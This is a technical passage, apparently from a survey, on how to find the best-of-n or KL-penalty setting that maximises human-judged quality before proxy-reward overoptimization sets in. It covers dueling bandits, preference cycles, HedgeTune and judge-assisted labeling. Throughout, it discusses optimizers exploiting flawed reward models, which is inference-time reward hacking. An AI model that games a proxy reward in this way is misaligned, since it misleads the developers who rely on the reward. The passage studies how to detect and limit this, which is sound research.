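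They tested the method on simulated users with real web search data, tuning 367 variables over ten million comparisons. The final ranking scored about 0.595, where 1 is perfect, while a standard method trained on relevance judgments of individual documents scored 0.612. Updating after every 100 comparisons worked as well as updating after each one, which is encouraging for developers who receive labels in batches.

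The method makes slow progress when the curve is flat. In the running example, with δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.01, it takes about 1,000 labels to halve the distance to the peak. Once near the peak, the setting keeps fluctuating around it with a standard deviation of about 0.19. A larger γ moves the setting to the peak faster but makes it fluctuate more.

No one seems to have published a dueling version of the single-peaked bandit that Poiani and colleagues analyzed, but their reason for concentrating on neighboring settings still applies if the better of any two settings wins more than half of their comparisons.

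In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) calculate how many comparisons it takes to find the best of several language models when some cost more to run than others. They assume only that one model, the Condorcet winner, beats each of the others more than half the time. At very high confidence, the cheapest plan compares each losing model only with the opponent that provides the most evidence against it per dollar, which may not be the overall winner.

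Direct comparison also reduces the number of labels needed to search over several settings. Identifying n = 25 as the best of n = 4, 10, 25, 68 and 256 with 95% confidence took at least about 150,000 labels when each setting's win rate was estimated separately. With the same confidence term and equal costs, the formula of Gharat and colleagues gives about 56,000 labels for direct comparisons, and about 22,000 if the candidate sets are nested.

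### Limits on searching by comparison

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, asked how quickly any method can find an optimum from noisy comparisons. In their model, the better of two settings wins with probability at least

1/2 + μ · gap^(κ − 1),

up to some maximum. The constant μ describes how reliable the comparisons are, and κ how quickly they become unreliable as the gap shrinks.

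If κ = 1, raters are equally reliable however close the settings are, and the loss can fall exponentially with the number of comparisons, T. If κ = 2, the raters' advantage over a coin toss is proportional to the gap, as it is under the logistic model near 50%. Jamieson and colleagues proved that in this case no method can guarantee a loss that shrinks faster than T^(−1/2), and that noisy measurements of individual settings have the same limit. Direct comparison therefore reduces the number of labels by a constant factor but does not change how fast that number grows as the developer requires more precision.

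Jamieson and colleagues proved the limits for problems with at least eight variables, so the limits are only a guide for a curve with one variable. The T^(−1/2) rate is slower than the N^(−2/3) rate that an adaptive design can achieve for loss, because they assume less smoothness.

They also designed a method that nearly matches their limit as T grows. For each variable, it runs a search similar to golden-section search and repeats every comparison until the winner is clear. An exact tie would stall this search, so the method samples additional settings. If two of three equally spaced settings are tied on a curve with a definite bend, the third must differ from them. In the running example, d = 1.2 and d = 1.8 are tied, but d = 1.8 beats d = 2.4 by 4.8 points.

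*Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026) describes later work on noisy comparisons, some of which assumes that every comparison has the same probability, above one half, of being correct. This assumption corresponds to κ = 1 and is a poor one near a flat peak, where comparisons between nearly equal settings are the least reliable.

### Preferential Bayesian optimization

Dueling bandit gradient descent discards each comparison after using it. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, González, Dai and colleagues (2017) instead fitted a Gaussian process to all the results so far. This statistical model assumes that similar settings behave similarly, and it estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It predicts the winner of any pair, including pairs that nobody has compared.

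Their most successful version chooses each pair in two steps:

1. Draw one plausible set of win probabilities from the model, and pick the setting with the highest average chance of beating the others.
2. Choose as its opponent the setting for which the model is least sure of the win probability.

The second step depends on uncertainty about the win probability, not about which setting will win the next comparison. If two settings are tied, the next winner is unpredictable no matter how many labels the developer has collected. A method that chose comparisons with the least predictable winners would keep collecting labels on ties near the peak.

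González and colleagues tested the method on four artificial functions, one with a single variable and three with two. On one of the two-variable functions, it found about as good a setting after 200 comparisons as a dueling bandit method found after 4,000. The bandit method treated about 900 settings as unrelated and had to try each of them at least once.

An overoptimization curve would probably show a smaller advantage, because it has one variable and a developer would test perhaps ten settings. The comparisons would also be much noisier, because the whole gain at the peak of the running example is 0.6 units of log-odds. Quality on the single-variable test function ranges over more than 20 units, so a good setting there almost always beats a bad one.

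### Choosing pairs in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models, has used adaptive pair selection with human voters. Users enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a rule that favors pairs for which one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty. It chooses pair a with probability proportional to

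s_a/√N_a − s_a/√(N_a + 1),

where N_a is the number of votes on that pair so far and s_a is the estimated noise. If two pairs are equally noisy and one already has four times as many votes, the rule chooses it only about an eighth as often.

Chiang and colleagues compared random pairing with the adaptive rule in a simulation. They fitted a score for each model to 213,576 real votes and generated new votes from those scores. Random pairing needed 6,800 votes to estimate the win rates of all pairs to a given precision, and the adaptive rule needed 4,400. For the models' overall scores, random pairing needed 17,200 votes and the adaptive rule 16,400, only 5% fewer.

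Adaptive selection could still be useful for finding a peak, even though the second saving is small. The rule is designed to measure every pair or model well, including the worst ones, but a developer looking for the peak can stop labeling settings that are clearly too low or too high.

Other recent work has used dueling bandits to select individual responses. *Duel-Evolve* (2026) applies Double Thompson Sampling to candidate answers from a language model. It draws both answers for each comparison at random, according to their estimated chances of being the best. A language model picks the winners, so the method saves no human labels.

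### From quality gaps to votes

Most of these methods assume that each setting has a single quality score and that a link function converts the gap between two scores into a win probability. With the logistic link, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which Chatbot Arena uses for its rankings and many developers use to train reward models. Under this model, the log-odds that A beats C equal the log-odds that A beats B plus the log-odds that B beats C.

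Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it fails for closely related models. Results against shared opponents implied that Llama 3 70B should beat the smaller Llama 3 8B 60.3% of the time, but it won 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them. Between versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted, which turns a predicted 55% win rate into 57%. One possible reason is that similar answers share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so voters decide on the few details that differ.

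This strengthens the case for direct comparison, because two settings of one language model are also closely related. In a simulation by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes measured the win rate between two related models to within 3 points, while an estimate from votes against other opponents stayed off by 2.5 points no matter how many votes it used. If the direct gap between settings were also 1.37 times as large as the earlier calculations assume, direct comparison would need about half as many labels as they suggest.

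The advantage for two settings is probably smaller. Voters also called ties more often between versions of the same model (44%) than between unrelated models (35%). In the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected, the multiplier for two responses from the same model was 1.17, and Bakshi and colleagues did not find the effect in the training split alone.

A multiplier like this changes the size of a gap but not which setting wins, so it cannot move the peak by itself. A bigger problem can arise when raters examine some pairs more carefully than others. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that an even split of votes can mean that two responses are equally good or that raters missed an important difference. For example, a hidden factual error may barely affect votes even if it matters a great deal. More labels of the same kind cannot show which explanation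 is right.

Xing also shows that fitted scores can rank the wrong option first even when the majority is right on every pair. Suppose A beats both B and C 52% of the time, and B beats C 60% of the time. A wins both of its comparisons, but if each pair gets the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry model gives B the highest score because of its larger margin over C. A developer should therefore check that the setting with the highest fitted score also beats its neighbors directly.

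### Cycles of preference

A single score per setting also rules out cycles, in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) excludes them too, because its definition of dueling bandits requires a complete order from best to worst. The definition also requires that if A ranks above B and B above C, A's margin over C is at least as large as both A's margin over B and B's margin over C.

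Real votes don't always satisfy these conditions. Among Arena votes on tasks with images, Gharat and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp beat all three. The existence of a Condorcet winner was the only structural assumption that held in every dataset they examined.

Chance can also produce apparent cycles. Xing tested whether it could explain those in 15,001 decisive Arena votes on 74 pairs of models. About 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was cyclic, compared with an average of 2.5% in data simulated with no true cycles (p = 0.008). The votes combine many prompts and voters, which can create cycles even if each person is consistent.

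This effect is small for a leaderboard but large relative to the differences near a flat peak. After correcting for noise, Xing estimates that the best single-score model loses 0.0013 bits of information per comparison. This corresponds to a typical error of about 2 percentage points in a predicted win rate, three times the gap between n = 10 and n = 25 in the running example. Different settings of one language model may produce fewer cycles than different models do, but this is not certain.

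A cycle could lead a search far past the peak. Suppose larger values of n produce slightly longer answers, and raters prefer the longer of two similar answers. Then n = 25 beats n = 10, n = 68 beats n = 25, and n = 256 beats n = 68. But when raters see n = 256 next to n = 10, the padding is obvious and they prefer n = 10. A search that compares only neighboring settings would continue to n = 256. Golden-section search could end in different places depending on which pairs it compared first. If no setting beats all the others, a rule that waits for a Condorcet winner might never stop.

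Comparing every setting with the starting model always produces a ranking, so no cycle can appear, but the ranking may depend on the choice of baseline. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found this dependence when language models did the judging. It is safer to compare the chosen setting with a few distant ones as well as its neighbors. These extra comparisons need relatively few labels because distant settings usually differ more. In the running example, about 600 nested labels are enough to detect that n = 25 beats n = 4.

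### A location without a height

Direct comparisons can locate the peak but cannot measure its height above the starting model, unless the starting model is one of the settings compared. Adding the same amount to the quality of every setting would leave all the win probabilities unchanged. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) notes that the scale of quality is also unknown, because doubling both the quality gaps and the raters' noise would leave the win probabilities unchanged too.

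A developer who needs the height of the peak can compare the chosen setting with n = 1 using fresh labels. Nesting hardly helps here because n = 1 and n = 25 return different responses on 96% of prompts. The same labels also check for cycles, because they would reveal a search that had climbed from neighbor to neighbor to a setting no better than the starting model.

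## Sharing labels across all best-of-n settings

Nested candidate sets let two settings share responses, and the same idea extends to every value of n. Best-of-4, best-of-25 and best-of-256 all choose among responses from the starting model. They differ only in how often they return a response of a given proxy rank, so a label on one response helps estimate the whole curve.

In the running example, 10,000 well-placed labels locate the peak between about n = 15 and n = 43, without a formula for the curve or a window of settings. The saving in labels comes from comparing nearby settings, and it does not apply to reinforcement learning, where training produces new responses.

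### One function behind the whole curve

Let u be a response's proxy percentile among the starting model's responses to the same prompt. Let r(u) be the average true reward of responses at that percentile. For human raters, we can define r(u) as the chance that a rater prefers such a response to a fresh one from the starting model. Best-of-n returns a response at percentile u with density n·u^(n−1), so its win rate is

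V(n) = ∫ r(u) · n·u^(n−1) du,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. At n = 1, every percentile counts equally.

Only r(u) depends on human judgment. The other factor is known exactly, and the table shows its value at four percentiles. A value of 2 means best-of-n returns a response at that percentile twice as often as the starting model.

| Proxy percentile | n = 4 | n = 25 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
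| 50th | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 90th | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 99th | 3.9 | 19.6 | 19.7 |
| 99.9th | 4.0 | 24.4 | 198 |

A label on a response at the 99th percentile is about equally relevant to n = 25 and n = 256. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that the curve depends on the proxy reward only through its ranking of responses, so changing the scores without changing their order has no effect on the curve.

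### Solving for the peak

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, used this relationship to calculate the best n directly. At the peak, a small increase in n leaves the win rate unchanged. Differentiating n·u^(n−1) with respect to n gives the condition

∫ r(u)(1 + n log u)u^(n−1) du = 0.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, solves this equation from a set of responses that have both a proxy score and a true score:

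1. Sort the responses by proxy score and replace each score with its percentile u.
2. For a trial value of n, multiply each true score by (1 + n log u)u^(n−1) and add up the results, which approximates the integral.
3. If the total is positive, the curve is still rising, so try a larger n. If it is negative, try a smaller one.
4. Repeat until the total is zero, then round n to a whole number.

Step 3 is ordinary root finding, for example by bisection. It needs no new responses or scores, because only the weights change with n.

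Khalaf and colleagues first tried a toy problem in which true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u). The best responses are then at the 92nd percentile, and true reward falls to zero at the top. Expected true reward under best-of-n is proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)). This is largest when n² = 156, or n ≈ 12.5, and HedgeTune found this peak exactly.

The method looks for a single root because Khalaf and colleagues rely on a theorem that the curve has at most one turning point. Gui and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee, that the curve has no more turning points than r(u) does. If r(u) turns several times, a root could mark a smaller peak or even a minimum. It is safer to calculate V(n) for every n, which needs no additional labels.

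### Experiments with HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues ran two experiments with language models. In the first, a small model from the open Pythia family wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and a reward model's scores for them served as the true reward. They then built a flawed proxy that agreed with the true reward except among the highest-scoring summaries, where it reversed the order. They varied the reversed share from 5% to 20%.

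True reward rose and then fell as n increased, and HedgeTune located the peaks. The researchers also tested soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n candidates at random but favors those with high proxy scores. When the proxy was wrong about only the top 5%, well-tuned soft best-of-n improved true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n for n of about 50 or more.

The second experiment was more realistic because the proxies' errors came from training. Khalaf and colleagues trained small proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels corrupted, and used them to score 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, supplied the true reward.

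Some runs had a clear peak, most visibly when the proxy was trained on fewer or noisier comparisons. In others, true reward fell from the start, so the best choice was n = 1. In a few, true reward fell or stayed flat before rising at large n. In such a run, a root of the peak condition can be the worst setting instead of the best, so a developer should check that the curve changes from rising to falling at that root.

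The second experiment used about 10 million true scores. At $1.30 each, that many human labels would cost $13 million. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that HedgeTune needs samples of the true reward and suggest getting them from a language model or a more expensive reward model. Their experiments therefore support the calculation but don't show how well it works with a few thousand yes-or-no answers.

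Gui and colleagues tested whether a limit on n chosen from one set of scored responses also helps on another. They used public data with 32 responses per prompt on five tasks with checkable answers, and ranked the responses with 13 reward models. For each of the 65 task and reward model pairs, they calculated the curve on half the data. If the four top-ranked responses were on average less accurate than all 32, they capped n at its best value on that half. Otherwise they kept n = 32.

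On the other half of the data, this rule improved accuracy by an average of 0.9 percentage points over always using n = 32. In the six combinations where the top-ranked responses were worse than average, it gained 9.2 points. The limits therefore also worked on new data where they mattered most, although these results relied on automatic correctness checks, which are much less noisy than human preferences.

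### Where the labels should go

When a developer measures settings separately, collecting labels "near the peak" means testing values of n close to the best one. With shared labels, it means choosing responses by percentile. The weight in the peak condition, (1 + n log u)u^(n−1), changes sign at

u = exp(−1/n),

which is about the 96th percentile for n = 25. Responses above this rank become more common as n increases, and responses below it become rarer. If the upper group is better, the developer should increase n.

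A response exactly at the 96th percentile has a weight of zero, so its label provides no information about whether n = 25 is the peak. The useful responses lie on both sides. To find out how to distribute the labels, let w(u) be the weight, σ(u) the noise in one label, and g(u) the density of labels at percentile u. If the developer fixes the number of labels in each narrow band of percentiles, the variance of the estimated integral from m labels is

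(1/m) ∫ w(u)²σ(u)²/g(u) du.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at least (1/m)(∫ |w(u)|σ(u) du)², and it reaches that minimum when

g(u) is proportional to |w(u)|·σ(u).

The best density is therefore the size of the weight times the noise level. The noise in a yes-or-no label stays close to 0.5 unless one side almost always wins, so the density depends mostly on the size of the weight.

The integral of w(u) from 0 to any percentile x is xⁿ log x. This equals −1/(en) at x = exp(−1/n) and zero at x = 1, so the negative and positive parts of w have the same size, and half of the labels belong on each side of exp(−1/n). For n = 25, the middle half of the lower group lies between the 86th and 92nd percentiles, and the middle half of the upper group lies between the 98.3rd and 99.6th.

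The slope of the curve against log n is then 1/e times the difference between the two groups' win rates. With m/2 labels in each group, that difference has a standard error of 1/√m. The table applies this to the running example, and its last column shows the number of labels at which the 95% margin of error equals the difference.

| n | Percentile where the weight changes sign | Upper group's win rate minus lower group's | Labels needed |
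|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77.9 | +12.0 points | 270 |
| 10 | 90.5 | +4.3 points | 2,000 |
| 25 | 96.1 | 0 | – |
| 68 | 98.5 | −3.0 points | 4,400 |
| 256 | 99.6 | −5.4 points | 1,300 |

Near the peak, the slope against log n falls by about 0.014 for each unit of log n. With m labels, the estimated peak therefore has a standard error of about 27/√m in log n, or 8.6/√m in distance d. For 10,000 labels, the interval runs from n = 15 to n = 43.

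A parabola fitted to three settings with a half-width of 0.75 needs about half as many labels as the percentile method for the same precision. However, the percentile method measures the slope at one value of n, so it avoids the parabola's bias on asymmetric curves.

Comparing neighboring settings directly with nested candidates also measures this slope, but it takes about 1.8 times as many labels as the percentile method if the gaps it measures equal the differences between win rates. If those gaps are 1.37 times as large, as Bakshi and colleagues found in log-odds for versions of the same model, the two methods need about the same number. The percentile method also loses its advantage when the settings are further apart, and the two methods are equally precise at a factor of two, such as n = 16 and n = 32. For n = 4 and n = 430, the percentile method saves only about 10% of the labels compared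 with measuring each setting separately, because the two settings return almost entirely different responses.

### A first batch for an unknown peak

The best density depends on the peak, which the developer doesn't know yet. Labeling responses at random, as in the input to HedgeTune, avoids this problem but takes about 12 times as many labels as the best density at n = 25, and about 120 times as many at n = 256, because most random responses have almost no chance of being returned.

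For a better first batch, the developer could divide the percentiles into ten bands that get narrower toward the top (the bottom half, the next quarter, the next eighth and so on) and collect the same number of labels in each. This takes about 2.2 times as many labels as the best density at n = 4, 1.8 times as many at n = 25, and 3.1 times as many at n = 256. One batch then covers the whole range with a modest number of extra labels, and later batches can concentrate on the two groups around the estimated peak.

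A developer can also reuse labels from an ordinary best-of-n study. If they collected labels at n = 25 and recorded each response's percentile, they can reweight those labels to estimate the win rate at n = 68, with about 1.7 times the variance of new labels collected at n = 68. Reweighting works less well for smaller n, because best-of-25 so rarely returns low-ranked responses that the variance has no upper limit when n is 12 or less.

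### Reusing one pool of responses

In practice, a developer knows a response's percentile only from its rank among a limited number of others. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) derived an estimator that accounts for this exactly. They were studying a language model that answers questions by browsing the web, and wanted to predict how much people would like its best-of-n answers.

The simplest approach is to generate n answers, score the winner and repeat. This uses n answers for every estimate and starts again for each new n. Nakano and colleagues instead generated one pool of N answers per question and considered every possible group of n answers from it. The answer with rank i, counting from the worst proxy score, wins a group if the other n − 1 members all rank below it. Its share of all the groups is

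w_i(n) = C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a pool of four answers and n = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The weighted average of the true scores is an unbiased estimate for every n up to N, because each group of n answers is itself a fair best-of-n trial. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a short explanation of the same estimator.

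Nakano and colleagues used a second reward model, trained on separate data, to supply the true scores. The resulting estimates predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. The researchers expected them to become too optimistic at large n, because strong enough selection would eventually exploit the second model's errors too.

With human raters, labeling the entire pool would be wasteful. The developer can choose rank i with probability g_i and ask a rater to compare that response with a fresh one from the starting model. If Y is 1 when the chosen response wins and 0 when it loses, the estimated win rate at n is the average over all labels of

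0.5 + (Y − 0.5)·w_i(n)/g_i.

Dividing by g_i corrects for the uneven choice of ranks, so the estimate is unbiased as long as every relevant rank has a nonzero probability of being chosen. Subtracting 0.5 from each label reduces the noise. To estimate the slope, the developer subtracts the estimate at n from the one at n + 1. The leading 0.5 cancels, which leaves the average of (Y − 0.5)·(w_i(n + 1) − w_i(n))/g_i.

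The method saves labels but not computation. With a pool of 256 responses per prompt and one label from each pool, 10,000 labels require 2.56 million responses. Taking two labels from each pool, one from the upper group and one from the lower, halves this number. Both groups then cover the same prompts, so differences in prompt difficulty cancel out of the slope.

### Thin tops and mixed prompts

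Large values of n depend on very few responses. At n = 64, about half of the returned responses come from the top 1% by proxy score. Gui and colleagues proved that changing r(u) only in the top fraction δ of responses changes the win rate at n by at most

(1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ) × the largest change in r(u).

Suppose that responses in the top 0.1% win 20% of the time instead of 60%. The win rate then falls by 1 point at n = 25 but by 25 points at n = 1,000. A developer who aimed labels at n = 25 would hardly detect the problem. Gui and colleagues conclude that no pool can show that quality keeps rising at values of n beyond the pool's size, so a developer should not extrapolate a rising curve.

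When combining prompts, the developer should calculate percentiles within each prompt before averaging, because best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt. Proxy scores are often higher on some prompts than on others, even when the responses are no better, so if the developer sorted all responses together, the top percentiles would mostly contain responses to high-scoring prompts. Gui and colleagues showed that the integral of this averaged r(u) gives the average win rate exactly.

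The averaged curve can still hide differences between prompts. If easy prompts peak at small n and hard prompts at large n, the average may have several turning points, and its highest point may suit neither group. Separate curves for different kinds of prompts would show these differences, but each would need its own labels.

### Standing in for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes which responses the model writes, so checkpoints do not share a fixed pool. However, there is a formula for the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. The ideal model produces response y with probability proportional to

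Q(y)·exp(b·s(y)),

where Q(y) is the starting model's probability, s(y) is the proxy reward, and b is larger when the penalty is weaker. A developer can imitate this model by giving each response in a pool a weight proportional to exp(b·s(y)). One set of labels then covers every penalty strength. As b increases, true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true and proxy reward under the current weights, so the peak is where this covariance reaches zero.

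Aouad and colleagues applied this exponential reweighting to their pools of 8,192 responses per prompt. The highest gold reward grew with the amount of training data in almost the same way as under best-of-n. They did not train any models with reinforcement learning, so the result shows only that two ways of reweighting a pool agree.

Best-of-Poisson, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, matches the ideal model even more closely. It draws the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and returns the candidate with the highest proxy reward. If the proxy reward is a response's percentile, the method's KL divergence is at most 0.007 higher than the ideal model's for the same average proxy reward. The match depends on using percentiles, because raw scores can have a few extreme values, and the ideal model's exponential weights then concentrate on those responses.

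The size of the pool limits how far reweighting can go. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) showed that accurate reweighting takes roughly exp(KL) samples. Stiennon and colleagues' summarization model with a KL of 3.8 would need about 45 responses per prompt, and the one with a KL of 19 about 180 million. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL of about 10 before true reward began to fall. A KL of 10 requires about 22,000 responses, but a pool of 8,192 cannot represent any KL above 9.

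A developer can monitor this limit by dividing the pool size by exp(KL), with KL calculated from the weights, as *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) suggests. At a KL of 5, a pool of 8,192 responses is equivalent to about 55 equally weighted ones. The estimate for each prompt then depends on a few responses with high proxy scores.

A larger pool would still describe only the ideal model, and real training may produce different models. Gao and colleagues needed different formulas for reinforcement learning and best-of-n, and a training algorithm may find responses that the starting model would almost never write. A checkpoint's response can have the same proxy percentile as one in the pool and be much worse, so r(u) does not apply to checkpoints. Reweighting can help choose which penalty strengths or checkpoints to test first, but raters still have to judge responses from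 the checkpoints themselves.

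## Letting a model judge do the early search

Checkpoints from reinforcement learning share no pool of responses, so someone has to judge each checkpoint's responses separately. Much of this work can go to a model judge, a language model or reward model that compares two responses as a rater would, usually for less than a cent per comparison. Measuring ten settings to within a percentage point takes about 96,000 judgments, which cost less than $1,000 from a model judge and about $125,000 from people.

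A developer can use a model judge to trace the whole curve, then pay people to label outputs only near its peak. Rafailov and colleagues did only the first step, with GPT-4 as the judge. The developer can also collect a small sample of human labels at each setting and use it to correct the judge's average there.

Narrowing the range works if the judge's error is about the same at every setting, even when its individual ratings are unreliable. Correcting the average saves labels only if the judge predicts individual labels well. A judge can be good at one and bad at the other. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, compared people's judgments of question-answering systems with a word-overlap score. The score agreed well with people on which systems were better, but its correlation with their judgments of one system's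 individual answers was only 0.31.

### Narrowing the range first

Suppose the judge picks the same response as a rater with probability s, whatever the setting. If people prefer the optimized model with probability P, the judge's win rate is

(1 − s) + (2s − 1)P.

This rises and falls with P, so the judge's curve peaks at the same setting as the human one, though it is flatter. With s = 0.7, the 65% peak of the running example appears as 56%. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, makes the same point about comparing two product versions. A judge that is equally accurate on both versions only rescales the difference between them, but a judge that is more accurate on one than the other can reverse the sign of that difference.

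A multi-fidelity bandit is a search that combines biased measurements that are easy to collect with accurate ones that are harder to collect. It can offer a guarantee if the judge's error is bounded. Let B be the most that the error can differ between any two settings, and suppose the developer has enough ratings to ignore their noise. If the judge's win rate is more than B higher at one setting than at another, the first setting is better, because the errors cannot explain the whole gap. The developer can therefore discard every setting whose win rate under the judge is more than B below the highest. If the developer deploys the judge's top setting without searching further, its true win rate will be at most B below the best available.

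In the running example, if B is 4 points and the judge happens to be exactly right, the developer keeps every setting from n = 4 to about n = 480. If B is 1 point, the developer keeps settings from about n = 9 to n = 95. The range is wide even with a fairly accurate judge because the peak is so flat.

The judge mainly replaces the first, exploratory batch of labels. This helps most when there are many settings to test, since Poiani and colleagues showed that the number of labels needed for the initial search can grow in proportion to the number of settings. But a parabola fitted to 10,000 labels works best with a wide window anyway, from about n = 4 to n = 430, so the judge's curve is mostly useful for deciding where to center it. The guarantee also requires knowing B, which the developer can learn only from human labels.

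### Correcting the judge's average

Suppose a developer has human labels Y for a random sample of m pairs at one setting, and judge ratings f for all N pairs at that setting. The corrected win rate is

average of Y + λ( average of f over all pairs − average of f over labeled pairs ).

If the labeled pairs happen to be ones where the judge rates the optimized model unusually highly, the bracket is negative and lowers the estimate. The bracket averages to zero over repeated random samples, so for any fixed λ the estimate is unbiased, even if the judge is badly biased.

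Statisticians call this a control variate. Chaganty and colleagues applied it to language systems and proved that no unbiased estimate using the same automatic score has a lower worst-case variance. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set λ to 1, so the estimate is the judge's average minus its average error on the labeled sample. They also extended the idea to medians and regression coefficients.

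The best λ is the covariance of Y and f divided by the variance of f. With unlimited judge ratings, the variance of the estimate is then

(1 − ρ²)·Var(Y)/m,

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the human labels.

| Correlation ρ | Variance that remains | Standard error with 400 labels | Labels for a margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.5 points | 9,600 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 2.2 points | 7,200 |
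| 0.7 | 51% | 1.8 points | 4,900 |

The choice of λ matters with yes-or-no ratings. Near a win rate of 50%, setting λ to 1 multiplies the variance by 2 − 2ρ, so a judge with a correlation of 0.5 doesn't reduce the variance, and a judge with a lower correlation increases it.

When judge ratings are limited, the saving falls from ρ² to ρ²(1 − m/N), where m is the number of human labels and N is the number of judge ratings. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives the example of a study that needs the precision of 200 human labels, with a ρ² of 0.7. The study needs 65 human labels if it has 2,000 judge ratings, or 100 human labels if it has 400. Ten judge ratings per human label are enough for 90% of the possible saving. At n = 25, however, that ratio requires generating about 260 responses for every human label.

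Disagreement between raters limits ρ. If two raters agree on a fraction a of pairs and the win rate is near 50%, the correlation between their labels is 2a − 1. Even a judge that predicted the average rater perfectly would have a ρ² of only 2a − 1 with a single rater's labels. At 73% agreement, the judge can therefore save at most 46% of the labels, and ρ can be at most about 0.68, slightly below 0.7.

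Giving raters a different task can reduce this noise. Chaganty and colleagues asked people to edit summaries instead of scoring them, which cut rater noise by a factor of about three relative to the real differences between summaries.

### How well judges predict raters

Chaganty and colleagues saved only 7% to 13% of the labels using the automatic scores available in 2018. Language models have improved on this, but the savings for human preferences are still modest. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested two judges, from the Mistral and Qwen families, on three sets of human preferences. They had each judge rate every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because a judge's rating can depend on which response comes first. Correcting the human estimates with these ratings left 62% to 95% of the squared error, equivalent to correlations of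 roughly 0.2 to 0.6.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. In simulations, a ρ² of 0.4 made a set of human labels as useful as one about one and a half times as large. None of the combinations that Liu and colleagues tested quite reaches 0.4. Stronger models may do better, but the ceiling set by rater disagreement applies to them too.

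Correlations are higher on tasks where people agree more. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.874 for GPT-4.5 on items where human annotators agreed at a kappa of 0.80. We can therefore infer little from this about the correlation to expect when raters choose between two good responses.

To compare two systems, the judge has to predict the difference between them. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show that the share of labels saved is about the squared correlation between human and automatic score differences. Even a negative correlation helps, since λ can be negative. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) found that the correlation also predicted the savings on Chatbot Arena. A developer can therefore estimate the saving from a small pilot. The pilot should use settings near the suspected peak,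 because a judge that easily recognizes bad responses may be poor at separating good ones, as Chaganty and colleagues found with their word-overlap score.

A correlation of 0.7 would reduce the 150,000 labels needed to identify n = 25 as the best of five settings to about 77,000.

### Choosing which responses people label

The judge's ratings can also guide the choice of pairs to label. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, label pair i with probability π_i, which is higher where the judge is less certain. Their estimate is the average over all pairs of

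f_i + (Y_i − f_i)·ξ_i/π_i,

where ξ_i is 1 if someone labels the pair and 0 otherwise. Dividing by π_i keeps the estimate unbiased, as dividing by g_i did for ranks in a shared pool. If every pair has the same probability, the method reduces to prediction-powered inference. The best probabilities are proportional to the typical size of the judge's error. In tests on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, the method saved up to 80% or more of the labels that ordinary estimation needed.

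Preference labels leave less room for improvement because most of the error comes from the raters. If a well-calibrated judge gives a response an 80% chance of winning, the typical error is 0.4, compared with 0.5 for an even match, so the best plan is close to random sampling. Liu and colleagues found that moving labels toward uncertain responses changed the squared error on preference data by between −7% and +4%.

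It can also backfire when the judge is confidently wrong. In one question-answering system Liu and colleagues studied, the judge was almost certain that the answers in its top group were supported by their sources, but people agreed on only 77% of them. The method cut that group's labels from 25 to 5, and the squared error rose by 72%. Responses that exploit a reward model could cause the same problem, since a judge with the same flaw as the reward model would confidently rate them highly.

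*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) and *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) both address poorly estimated uncertainty, the latter by learning a smoother labeling rule. But a much simpler method is hard to beat. The developer sorts the responses at one setting into about ten groups by judge score, labels a random sample from each group in proportion to its size, and averages the labels. Compared with sampling without these groups, this reduced the squared error by 7% to 14% on Chatbot Arena, 18% to 29% on AlpacaFarm and 30% to 38% on HelpSteer3. A further linear correction could remove at most 3.5% of the remaining error. On the question-answering data, an adapted version of robust sampling beat the simple method for only 4 of 19 systems.

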